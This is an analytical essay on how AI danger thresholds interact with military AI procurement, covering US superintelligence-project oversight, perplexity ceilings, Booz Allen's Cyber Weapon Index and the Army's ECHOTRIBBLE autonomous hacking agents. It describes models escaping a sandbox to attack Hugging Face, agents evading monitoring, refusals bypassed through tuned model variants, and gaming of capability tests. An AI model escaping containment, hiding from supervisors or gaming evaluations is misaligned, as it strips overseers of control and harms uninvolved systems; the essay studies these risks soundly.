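Their example gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires that a country racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps these two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11%.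 This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for winning alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of *p* and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who favor a project could reasonably choose a higher payoff, particularly if they expect a US superintelligence to be controllable. Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could decide to build. If it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, building looks safer. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision.

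Their argument partly supports the narrower claim about thresholds. It explains why very fast improvement through automated research would make a system both valuable to a military program and hard to control. It does not show that the threshold would stop triggering caution. The states in their model understand the danger and would hold back if they trusted each other, so a well-informed government might treat automated research as the best reason to stop. Their argument leads to a neglected threshold only if we also assume that leaders underestimate the risk or fear the rival more. The argument also covers only superintelligence. An agency that buys a better hacking model gains a useful but not decisive advantage, which is unlikely to provoke anyone to bomb a data center.

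### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Harris and Harris reply that people who worry about losing control should want the United States to be as far ahead as possible, because a longer lead gives more time to develop the tools to control a superintelligence. They would secure the laboratories before speeding up research, since a thief could otherwise use every advance. Until the project can control broader systems, they want it to build the narrowest tools that give a lasting advantage. They concede that pushing forward close to superintelligence without the tools to control it could cause more problems than it solves.

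This is a serious argument for a government project. An American company that paused today might only hand the lead to whoever had stolen its model, and a company cannot by itself defend against a foreign intelligence service. But a lead helps safety only if the developer is willing to slow down and give it up, and none of the three proposals specifies how much of the lead the project must give up or what finding would require it to do so.

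The other reply is that rivals will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, partly because Russia had spent years violating the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. They would consider an agreement only if it required no trust, for example through tamper-proof monitoring built into AI chips, which they thought was years away.

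Both sides agree that a superintelligence project would be too big to hide. Katzke and Futerman argue that this makes an agreement easier to verify, because satellites can spot an enormous new data center. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors inside the building would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computation from prohibited computation. A rival could therefore see that the United States had a large data center without knowing whether AI agents inside were automating research.

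How close the rival is also matters. Harris and Harris cite a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, about $275 billion after adjusting for local prices, as a sign that China is already racing. But investment in data centers is weak evidence of a superintelligence project, since ordinary AI services need them too. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress. Several scientists on the original Manhattan Project later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. She would therefore separate the people assessing China's progress from those building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

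In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI published China's own danger thresholds in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. In accompanying tests, the laboratory checked models for dangers including hacking and uncontrolled automated AI research, and found none past a red line at that time.

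China's armed forces are buying AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. The sellers included state-owned defense companies, universities and younger private firms. The notices support the view that military demand for AI would continue if the US abstained. They do not show that China is racing to superintelligence or that a Chinese red line has become a requirement. A red line becomes a requirement only when a buyer asks for a capability on the laboratory's list at or above the red line's level, and award notices record purchases rather than test scores.

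### Who could call a halt?

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized government AGI project safer, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She begins with three triggers for reports from technical staff to the leadership. The first is a fixed interval, perhaps every quarter. The second is a set increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. She cites company policies that called for new tests after a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. The third is any capability on a list drawn up in advance, which staff would have to report while it was still well below the level that requires a pause.

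One proposal for reports too urgent to wait for a meeting is modeled on CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence that dates from 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An AGI project could use a similar channel to alert the President and the project's safety bodies at the same time.

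Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever ordered the halt might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour. A credible concern would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume the run. The President could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same colleague, because the data center would have no outside connection that allowed a remote shutdown.

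The board would have to approve four kinds of step in advance: starting a training run, moving from initial training to the next stage, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which a supermajority of the board would have to accept. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, any two members could stop the project.

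The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it binding authority over technical safety, which is more than some nuclear oversight bodies have. It would not decide how to use AI against rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two are hard to separate, since board members who worry about falling behind China may tolerate more risk without noticing. She suggests that the President nominate members and the Senate confirm them, as with those nuclear bodies. A President who wanted to move quickly could then seek nominees who shared that priority.

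The pressure on junior staff would be greater. A researcher who stops the country's most important defense program on ambiguous evidence may lose a great deal if the alarm is false. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes whistleblower protection and a process that lets staff object anonymously through a representative. She also takes seriously the risk that a saboteur could use safety as an excuse to stop the work. A more cautious version would let staff only request a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly. That would make sabotage harder, but the review would delay a halt, and she does not rule out that a system could get out of control within hours.

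For automated research, she wants a fixed limit on how much AI may speed up the work. If research moves 30 times as fast, human oversight could need at least 30 times as many hours, so a project with 100 full-time reviewers would need 3,000. Such a limit would set an upper bound based on safety instead of usefulness, which military requirements normally lack.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government project has one advantage over competing companies, because it could set one group of pause thresholds without fear that a domestic rival would undercut them, though it would still have China as a rival. If her project paused over an imminent catastrophic risk that it could not soon fix, the United States would tell China about it, ideally with verifiable evidence, and begin work on a nonproliferation treaty. People who share the distrust that Harris and Harris describe would see this as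 a chance for China to overtake the United States. She accepts that present methods cannot support full safety cases for much more advanced models, so her rules would probably delay AGI. Under her design, a government project could keep its thresholds as triggers for caution, but it would lose much of the speed that the commission wanted.

### Agreed ceilings

Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the bleaker of the two game-theory models. The petition fits either model, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also want a rule that binds everyone.

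In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a rule. Their post, described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, asks AI companies to agree on ceilings for how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each ceiling only by showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the ceilings could rise as safety methods improved. The first ceiling would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where that ceiling should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

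The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next word or piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

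Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published his company's own loss figures. He argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. The first is that loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, when they practice tasks and are rewarded for good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a ceiling based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

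The measure is also easy to game. A company could avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Military vendors profit from high scores, so an evaluator who worked for both a safety regime and a buyer would have to catch both cheating that lowers scores and cheating that raises them.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

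A perplexity ceiling might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading companies, a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, because a ceiling would concentrate effort on the kinds of training it did not cover.

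Kaplan wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure would come close to measuring the milestone. A government project could use it to enforce a limit or to judge whether the project was winning.

Companies already recognize that such disclosures can help their competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the company's perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. A military project would have more to lose by publishing its research speed, since a rival that saw the figure jump would know that the United States was about to widen its lead. An agreement among companies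 would not oblige the project to publish that figure.

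## Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index: one test read in two ways

On September 2, 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton released the Cyber Weapon Index (CWI), which ranks AI models by hacking ability. The index tests whether a model can carry out an entire intrusion with no human involved, an ability that many company safety frameworks treat as a danger threshold. Booz Allen concludes that the United States must defend itself against such models and should lead in using them.

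The firm has a commercial interest in both conclusions. Booz Allen (2026) announced the report together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product that disrupts AI attackers by manipulating what they see on a network. A Booz Allen sales sheet offers the Defense Department and intelligence agencies both offensive and defensive products, and lists research into previously unknown software flaws. According to Intelligence Community News' *Booz Allen announces “One Battlespace” approach to cyber*, more than 8,000 of the firm's employees work on offensive and defensive cyber missions. GovConWire's *Booz Allen Reports Strong Profitability in FY2026* puts its annual revenue at $11.2 billion, down 6.4%, and describes heavy investment in AI and cyber. Booz Allen makes none of the models it ranked, so it has no obvious reason to favor one, but it does gain if readers decide that the threat is urgent.

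### How the test works

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested nine American and nine Chinese models by having them attack a realistic corporate network. Each model controlled its own computer and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software, because Booz Allen wanted to measure the model alone. The firm repeated every test because the same model can do well on one run and badly on the next.

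Half of a model's score is its Vulnerability Research Score (VRS), which measures how well it finds flaws in compiled software (machine code) without the source code. Booz Allen tested models on a small program with a planted flaw, much like those in older benchmarks, and a large software library with a real flaw that was new to testers.

The other half is the Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS), which measures how far a model gets through an intrusion. The network ran Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and the goal was administrator control of the whole network. Booz Allen divides the route into seven stages, starting with reconnaissance. Each model attempted the intrusion with and without a stolen employee login.

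To score the intrusions, Booz Allen used network traffic, security logs, intrusion sensors and a transcript of the model's commands. A model therefore got no credit for access that it only claimed to have. The index is the average of the two scores:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, scored 74 for vulnerability research and 86 for intrusion, so its index was the average, 80.

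The choice to weight the two halves equally affects the ranking. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 38 on both vulnerability research and intrusion, for an index of 38. GLM-5.2, also Chinese, scored 27 and 47, for an index of 37. If intrusion counted twice as much as vulnerability research, GLM-5.2 would lead by 40 to 38. An agency that wanted to break into networks might well prefer those weights, while a software company looking for bugs would not.

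Booz Allen does not explain how it combines the two software tests. It says that models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models have a VRS of 0. Outsiders cannot reconcile these results without knowing how the tests are weighted, which would be a serious defect if an agency put the score in a contract.

### How the models scored

Mythos scored far higher than Grok-4.5 (49) and GPT-5.6 Sol (46). Six models scored between 33 and 38, one scored 23, and the other eight scored between 4 and 17.

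Four models gained full control of the network in at least some attempts. Another four got as far as moving between machines, two obtained further credentials, seven got in but achieved little more, and one never got in. But Booz Allen says that only Mythos can execute the full kill chain. In the critique *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) infers that a model must succeed reliably to get full marks. Mythos took control in every attempt with a stolen login and was the only model to succeed without one.

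Booz Allen also finds "no substantial differentiation" between American and Chinese models, but its table contradicts this, with the American models averaging 38 and the Chinese models 19. The averages depend on which models the firm picked, but even the best Chinese model scored less than half of what Mythos did.

Booz Allen soon reissued the report with an addendum that supersedes these rankings where noted. By Sanabria's reading of the new results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in completing the intrusion reliably, and three other models completed it occasionally. By October 28, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models and counted three at what it calls the autonomous frontier. Claude Opus 5 now led, gaining full control in every attempt, with and without a login. The best intrusion score by a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American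 model.

In the original report, Booz Allen predicted that most models would be able to complete the full chain within six months. Tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, make this plausible for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models in 2025. But this is little evidence about most models, since many in the index are far weaker than GLM-5.2. Aspen Digital describes another outside check, a joint British and American government evaluation that placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading models. The index ranks them in the same order.

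### From "critical threshold" to "overmatch"

Booz Allen says AI has crossed a "critical threshold" from helping human hackers to running operations itself, and cites the Hugging Face incident as an example. It does not tie this threshold to a score. It also says that completing the full kill chain "is not the threshold for danger", because a model that manages only part of an intrusion still reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs.

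Under a company framework, a finding like this would lead to safeguards on the model. Booz Allen also calls for protecting the most advanced models from adversaries, and for vetting, logging and monitoring the defenders who get access to them. But in the same list of findings, it says that the United States can create "competitive overmatch", a military term for an advantage so large that an opponent cannot effectively respond.

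Booz Allen wants this advantage in offense as well as defense. It argues that a country with strong offense is still exposed if its defense is weak, and that defending alone gives up the initiative. It recommends that the United States "aggressively develop" AI agents to speed up authorized offensive operations, while building defenses that respond at machine speed. US law largely cannot reach foreign and open-weight models, so in the firm's view regulation alone cannot provide an advantage.

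Most of the detailed recommendations are defensive. Booz Allen wants power, water, healthcare and other critical services to face binding deadlines for showing that they can contain an AI-enabled intrusion. The report sets no minimum score for an American hacking system, so it is not an acquisition requirement. But it gives an agency a score to use and a reason to want a high one, and Booz Allen, itself a contractor, already knows how to measure it.

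The firm pays less attention to safeguards for controlling offensive agents, though it warns that agents may bypass controls or keep operating in ways their users did not expect. It would let trusted defensive agents take limited actions on their own, such as patching exposed flaws, with appropriate human oversight. It says offensive operations must be authorized but proposes no comparable limits on what an agent may do unsupervised.

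### A score of 80 against a line of 60

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80 on a test like Booz Allen's, which has a cutoff of 60. If the cutoff is a danger threshold, the developer has to install safeguards or stop, but if it is a minimum requirement, the model passes and an agency can buy it.

The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model scores 55 in a quick test without tools and 80 in a thorough test. The vendor then trains it on practice networks that closely resemble the test, and its score rises to 92, although it would still score 80 on an unfamiliar network.

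| Test | Score | If 60 is a danger threshold | If 60 is a minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, without tools | 55 | No safeguards required | Agency rejects the model |
| Thorough, with tools | 80 | Safeguards required | Agency can accept it |
| Thorough, after training on similar networks | 92 | Safeguards required | Agency can accept it, and it beats a rival at 85 |

A developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards gains from weak elicitation, because a score of 55 lets it continue as before. A bidder gains from strong elicitation and from training the model to the test. The quick test understates the danger by 25 points, while training to the test overstates the model's usefulness by 12 points.

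Booz Allen's own tests show how much elicitation can matter. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet ranked 15th on its own, with a score of 13, but rivaled Mythos when the firm gave it an attack harness. The harness is software that connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from mistakes. Booz Allen published no score for the combination, but if "rivaled" means a score close to 80, the harness added about 60 points. A developer that tested only the bare model could honestly have reported a score far below a threshold of 60. The index has the same limitation because it leaves out harnesses by design, and Booz Allen warns readers against judging risk by the model alone.

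Safety testers and buyers would also interpret refusals differently. In the October tests, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because Booz Allen did not have special authorization from their developers. A safety tester would consider the resulting scores too low, since an attacker might find a way around the refusal, while a buyer would consider them accurate, since the product did not do the job. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk so readers can tell a refusal from a lack of ability. If a contract included only the score, a misuse safeguard would count as a failure.

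A bidder could avoid the problem by offering a different version of its model. When Booz Allen asked for an attack that evaded detection, OpenAI's general model refused, but its version tuned for cyber work carried it out.

However, developers sometimes want high scores, because they sell models to people who defend networks and a high score attracts those customers. OpenAI also put safeguards on Astra before its tests had settled the model's rating. Developers do have an incentive to elicit capabilities weakly, but nothing in the index shows that any developer has acted on it.

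### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. A hacking score is useful because it usually rises and falls with a model's general ability to break into networks. Once a contract depends on the score, a bidder can raise it by improving that ability or by tailoring the model to the quirks of the test, and the second is often cheaper.

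The formula for the index allows this. Another invented model scores 30 for vulnerability research and 50 for intrusion, so its index is 40. Its developer trains it on small programs with planted flaws until its vulnerability score reaches 70. The index is now (70 + 50) / 2 = 60, so the model meets a requirement of 60 even though it is no better at breaking into a network.

Booz Allen has some evidence that older benchmarks overstate what models can do. Models did very well on the planted flaw, but nine leading models scored zero on the genuine one. One of them analyzed the right part of the software but judged it safe. Only Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. The genuine flaw was also subtler and sat in far more code, so the gap in scores does not prove that developers had trained to the test.

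A cleaner check is to write new questions as hard as the old ones. In 2024, the data company Scale AI did this with about a thousand school arithmetic problems modeled on GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, as Goodhart's law would predict, but the leading models did about as well as before. Astra likewise did well on OpenAI's newer exploit-writing test. Training to the test seems to be a much bigger problem for some models than for others. Neither check involved a government contract, which would give developers a stronger reason to train to the test.

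Testers can make this harder by keeping the networks and flaws secret and changing them often. Because Booz Allen uses logs, a model can't score points with false claims, but a vendor can still train it on similar networks. A classified benchmark, like the one a June 2026 executive order calls for, should be harder to train toward, but outsiders could not check whether it measures the right thing.

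### Why a buyer might test better

The strongest counterargument is that buyers may measure danger better than sellers do. An agency that buys a weak hacking tool wastes money and may ruin an operation, so it has good reason to test the model's full abilities on a realistic network. Booz Allen, which works for such buyers, found a harness effect that tests of bare models miss, and showed that refusals can disappear when the model's configuration changes. If a developer's quick test gives a score of 13 and a buyer's thorough test gives 80, the buyer's result is the better warning.

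Defenders need the same measurements. Power grid operators, for example, need to know whether an attacker with a stolen password can gain full control before their staff respond. Booz Allen wants the government to test American and foreign models continuously and to update the requirements for critical infrastructure as the results change. If agencies avoided measuring offensive ability for fear of encouraging it, they would leave defenders less informed without hindering attackers.

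Still, a test that suits a buyer may need changes before it can serve as a warning. Sanabria points out that the index omits costs, and that even a five-figure bill might deter ordinary criminals. Such a bill would hardly deter an intelligence agency, so two models with the same score could be equally useful to the agency but pose very different risks if criminals used them. Booz Allen seems to recognize this gap, because it wants developers to disclose the cost and computing power needed for serious attacks.

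Sanabria also assumes that nobody was trying to stop the models. Booz Allen describes the network as defended and equipped with intrusion sensors, but does not mention anyone responding to the alarms. Responses could matter a great deal. In separate tests, Booz Allen's techniques for deceiving AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%, although that figure is also advertising for Guile. If the figure is even roughly right, the index overstates both how dangerous and how useful a model would be against a prepared target.

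Secrecy is another obstacle, because an agency testing a classified tool would be unlikely to publish its scores as Booz Allen did. The firm also recommends a national program to test models independently of their vendors. Booz Allen would be a natural candidate to help run such a program, and it would be independent of the model makers but not of the agencies that buy its offensive tools.

AISI has tested models' hacking abilities without looking for a tool to buy. For the tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it ran OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that refusals could not hide what the models were able to do. The simulated network, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI builds such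 networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so it is not entirely separate from people who might want these abilities, but it did publish the result.

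## Army Cyber Command's ECHOTRIBBLE program: autonomous hacking as a requirement

Army Cyber Command began asking companies for AI agents for offensive hacking in June 2026, before Booz Allen recommended in September that the United States develop them. The command defends the Army's networks and hacks military targets. Through its ECHOTRIBBLE program, it is seeking software that can move through a computer network by itself, pick out targets and disable them.

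### What the Army asked for

The Army is buying the software through a nonprofit hub, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC). According to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*, the hub works with the command under an "other transaction" agreement, a kind of contract that lets the military pay for prototypes without following most procurement rules.

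Much of the paperwork is on the hub's website under the name "Agentic C2 Framework Tool" (C2 stands for command and control), so the program is hardly top secret, as Pearl (2026) points out in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, adds details from documents that The Intercept obtained, including one that the command sent to potential contractors and another that answers their questions.

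The agents must navigate infrastructure on their own and identify and neutralize targets. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a requirement from a public event page that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The tool must also work in cloud systems, contested systems and "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to other networks.

According to the answers for contractors, ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralizing a target could mean disabling a threat completely or temporarily, or deleting it. The documents also use "threats/targets" as a single category, although removing hostile software from a machine and disabling an opponent's computer require very different decisions.

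Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarizes more of The Intercept's report. The agents would move from device to device, report little to the Army, hide any messages they had to send, and delete themselves when they finished. In an example from the Army's slides, the software starts on a laptop and makes copies of itself adapted to other devices on the same network.

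The only limit described in the published accounts is that the Army could give the agents some "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack. The documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior". The accounts describe no requirement for a person to approve an attack, no test of accuracy and no means of stopping an agent. The command did not respond when The Intercept asked how it would prevent accidental damage.

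The published phrase "minimal human oversight" fits two readings with very different consequences for safety. It could describe only an ability the agent must have, since an agent inside a disconnected network can't ask anyone for permission. Under this reading, a commander could still approve each mission in advance, and could require approval for individual actions wherever a link existed. The phrase could also mean that the Army wants less human involvement because people are slow.

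Companies submitted 65 white papers. Five companies presented at an online event from October 6 to 8, and the assessment team picked one, which the hub has not named. Stanciuc reported on October 20 that a statement of work and a contract were still to come. According to the slides, a prototype was due around November 23, about six months after work began. That looks optimistic, since the vendor still had no contract in October. Pearl found it unclear whether the Army had any working tool.

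Unlike Booz Allen's report, ECHOTRIBBLE's documents contain a requirement, but they set no threshold, such as a minimum success rate. The statement of work will matter more because it has to turn this broad wording into deliverables that the Army can check.

### How close the match is

The requested abilities resemble several that AI developers treat as warnings.

| What ECHOTRIBBLE's documents ask for | Nearest company threshold or concern | How close |
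|---|---|---|
| Moving through networks and disabling targets with minimal human oversight | The industry's second hacking threshold, an entire attack with no human involved | Close, though a person may have to get the software in first |
| Working in contested, cloud and disconnected systems | OpenAI's High and Critical levels, which depend partly on how well defended the target is | Unclear, because the Army states no level of defense |
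| Copying itself to other devices | Self-replication across servers | Mostly only apparent |
| Hiding from the target and reporting back little | A model's ability to evade monitoring | Only apparent, but it affects control |

The first match is close because the Army's requirement and the company threshold both depend mainly on the system carrying out the operation without a person directing each step. But a tool could meet the Army's requirement and still fall short of the company threshold. In the slides' example, the software is already on a laptop inside the network, so someone else may have done the difficult work of breaking in.

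Copying is a weaker match because computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s without any intelligence. Developers worry about a model that moves itself to new servers and keeps running after its operators lose control of it. ECHOTRIBBLE's copies would delete themselves after one mission, so they would pose that danger only if the deletion or the limits on copying failed.

Stealth raises a similar problem. The Army wants agents that hide from the enemy, while developers worry about models that hide from the people supervising them. But an agent that rarely communicates is hard for both the enemy and its own operators to watch, and the operators may learn of a mistake only after the agent has finished.

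Similar wording does not show that the Army copied a company's threshold, because anyone who wanted to automate an intrusion would ask for roughly these abilities. Much stronger evidence would be a contract that requires a minimum score on a test built by safety researchers, or an Army document that cites a danger threshold as the goal.

The frameworks bind the companies that publish them, so their effect depends on which model a vendor uses. A vendor using an OpenAI model would have to deal with OpenAI's safeguards, while one using an open-weight model could remove any built-in safeguards. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in August that his command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models for its own agents, citing cost and a lack of AI governance (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*). His remark may not apply to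 ECHOTRIBBLE.

Booz Allen's tests suggest that the Army could get strong results from weaker models with a good harness. If it uses such models, it could reach a dangerous level of ability without any company having to decide whether its model had crossed a threshold. In that case, the Army would not have turned a warning threshold into a goal, because the threshold would never have applied.

### Who accepts the risk

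The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build its own agents. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, about ten people develop the agents and their harnesses and train each agent for a particular job. In August DefenseScoop reported that some agents were playing the attacker in exercises, and that 17 agent-based teams searched the Defense Department's own network every day. Budgets in this field had been small. US Cyber Command, the joint command responsible for military cyber operations, had requested only about $5 million for its first dedicated AI project in fiscal 2026.

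Eubank's rule in August was that people are responsible for all risk and no agent could accept it on its own behalf. His staff met daily to decide on guardrails. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying the biggest lesson his command had learned was the need to "determine risk acceptance" for agents.

In October he said that all work still had a person in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that people watch an agent do a routine task, and a governance board inside the command then decides whether it may do that task unsupervised. Each team of agents checks in with its human team every day.

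Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, an agent does three months of human work between daily checks. Staff who also watch the agents during the day would catch more, but they would have to review the work about 90 times as fast as an officer used to produce it.

Eubank made these remarks on October 12, four days after the assessment team picked a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE. They don't contradict the program, because he was describing present practice and ECHOTRIBBLE is a future product. But the command can change his rule, and he expects to relax it. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that at the same conference he said none of the command's agents had so far strayed, and spoke of working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

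Loosening supervision after good performance is sensible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If an agent drafts reports well for three months, an officer can reasonably stop checking every sentence. The same record is much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform in an attack on a foreign network, where the layout is unfamiliar, defenders may try to deceive the agent, and mistakes may go unnoticed. Good behavior on the Army's own network should therefore not be enough to justify releasing agents on foreign networks.

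The governance board is also not an independent evaluator. It belongs to the command that wants the agents' speed, and Eubank told DefenseScoop that AI was important because "we should stay ahead of everybody else". One advantage of this arrangement is that the people who decide also have to answer for the result. But no outsider has to approve before an agent works alone, and outsiders don't learn when the board refuses.

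### Project Griffin and the missing kill switch

An Army program to defend its networks has much more explicit safeguards. In April the Army invited 14 companies, including OpenAI and Booz Allen, to work through an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis in which an adversary launched continuous cyberattacks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes the exercise as a study of how AI agents could fend off such attacks. AFCEA reports that the Army then identified about 20 useful capabilities and chose three projects, including Project Griffin.

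Griffin's agents would take in data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders, for example by temporarily blocking a connection or patching a flaw. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* reports that the solicitation requires administrators to have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher tiers within seconds, an "undo" function and a complete record of the system's actions. Administrators must also be able to set and audit "confidence thresholds", which govern how the system may respond.

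Such a threshold concerns how sure the system is about a particular case, unlike a danger threshold or a minimum requirement. An administrator might let the system block a suspicious connection for an hour at 80% confidence but require 99% before it changes a critical server. The Army can tolerate more wrong blocks because they are easy to reverse.

The Army wrote control safeguards into a requirement for AI agents the same summer it was soliciting ideas for ECHOTRIBBLE. That is good evidence against the claim that military buyers always come to see safeguards as defects. DefenseScoop quotes Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber work, as worrying that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give adversaries something new to attack. Even so, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would work with a human operator but might in future respond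 autonomously.

The Army asked for a kill switch in Griffin but, on the published evidence, not in ECHOTRIBBLE, possibly for technical reasons. Griffin would run on the Army's own network, where administrators can always reach it. A kill switch on a foreign network needs a communication channel that the enemy might notice, and a disconnected system may have no channel at all. A detailed log left on the target would also help investigators work out who had attacked it.

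A vendor could build in other limits that work without a link, such as a fixed expiry time, a cap on the number of copies or a rule that the agent stops when it is unsure where it is. ECHOTRIBBLE's predefined triggers and self-deletion could act as such limits if the Army specified them carefully. The Army may have left these details to the statement of work, since Griffin's solicitation seems to be a more detailed document. If that statement also lacks such limits, the case that the Army treats control safeguards as a burden will be much stronger.

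### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including a prototype meant only for internal use. The company had tried to contain them in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the models as doggedly pursuing a narrow task and sees no indication that OpenAI wanted them to attack anyone else.

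The Intercept lists the Hugging Face incident among several in which agents attacked systems, including an Australian government computer and the software platform RubyGems, without any command to attack. That description is a little misleading here, because the models were taking a hacking test and went beyond the target they had. This makes the case more relevant to ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would also have an offensive task and some freedom in how to carry it out.

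The incident shows that the danger is real but doesn't show how often military agents would stray. OpenAI's later tests of Astra suggest that training can reduce the problem, but an Army agent built on a different model might not have had such training.

Army officials took the incident as a reason for both care and speed. Sok called it a "reality check". He pointed out that the damage was unintended, and asked his audience to imagine what an adversary could do on purpose. Eubank answered that his own agents had stayed within a tight framework.

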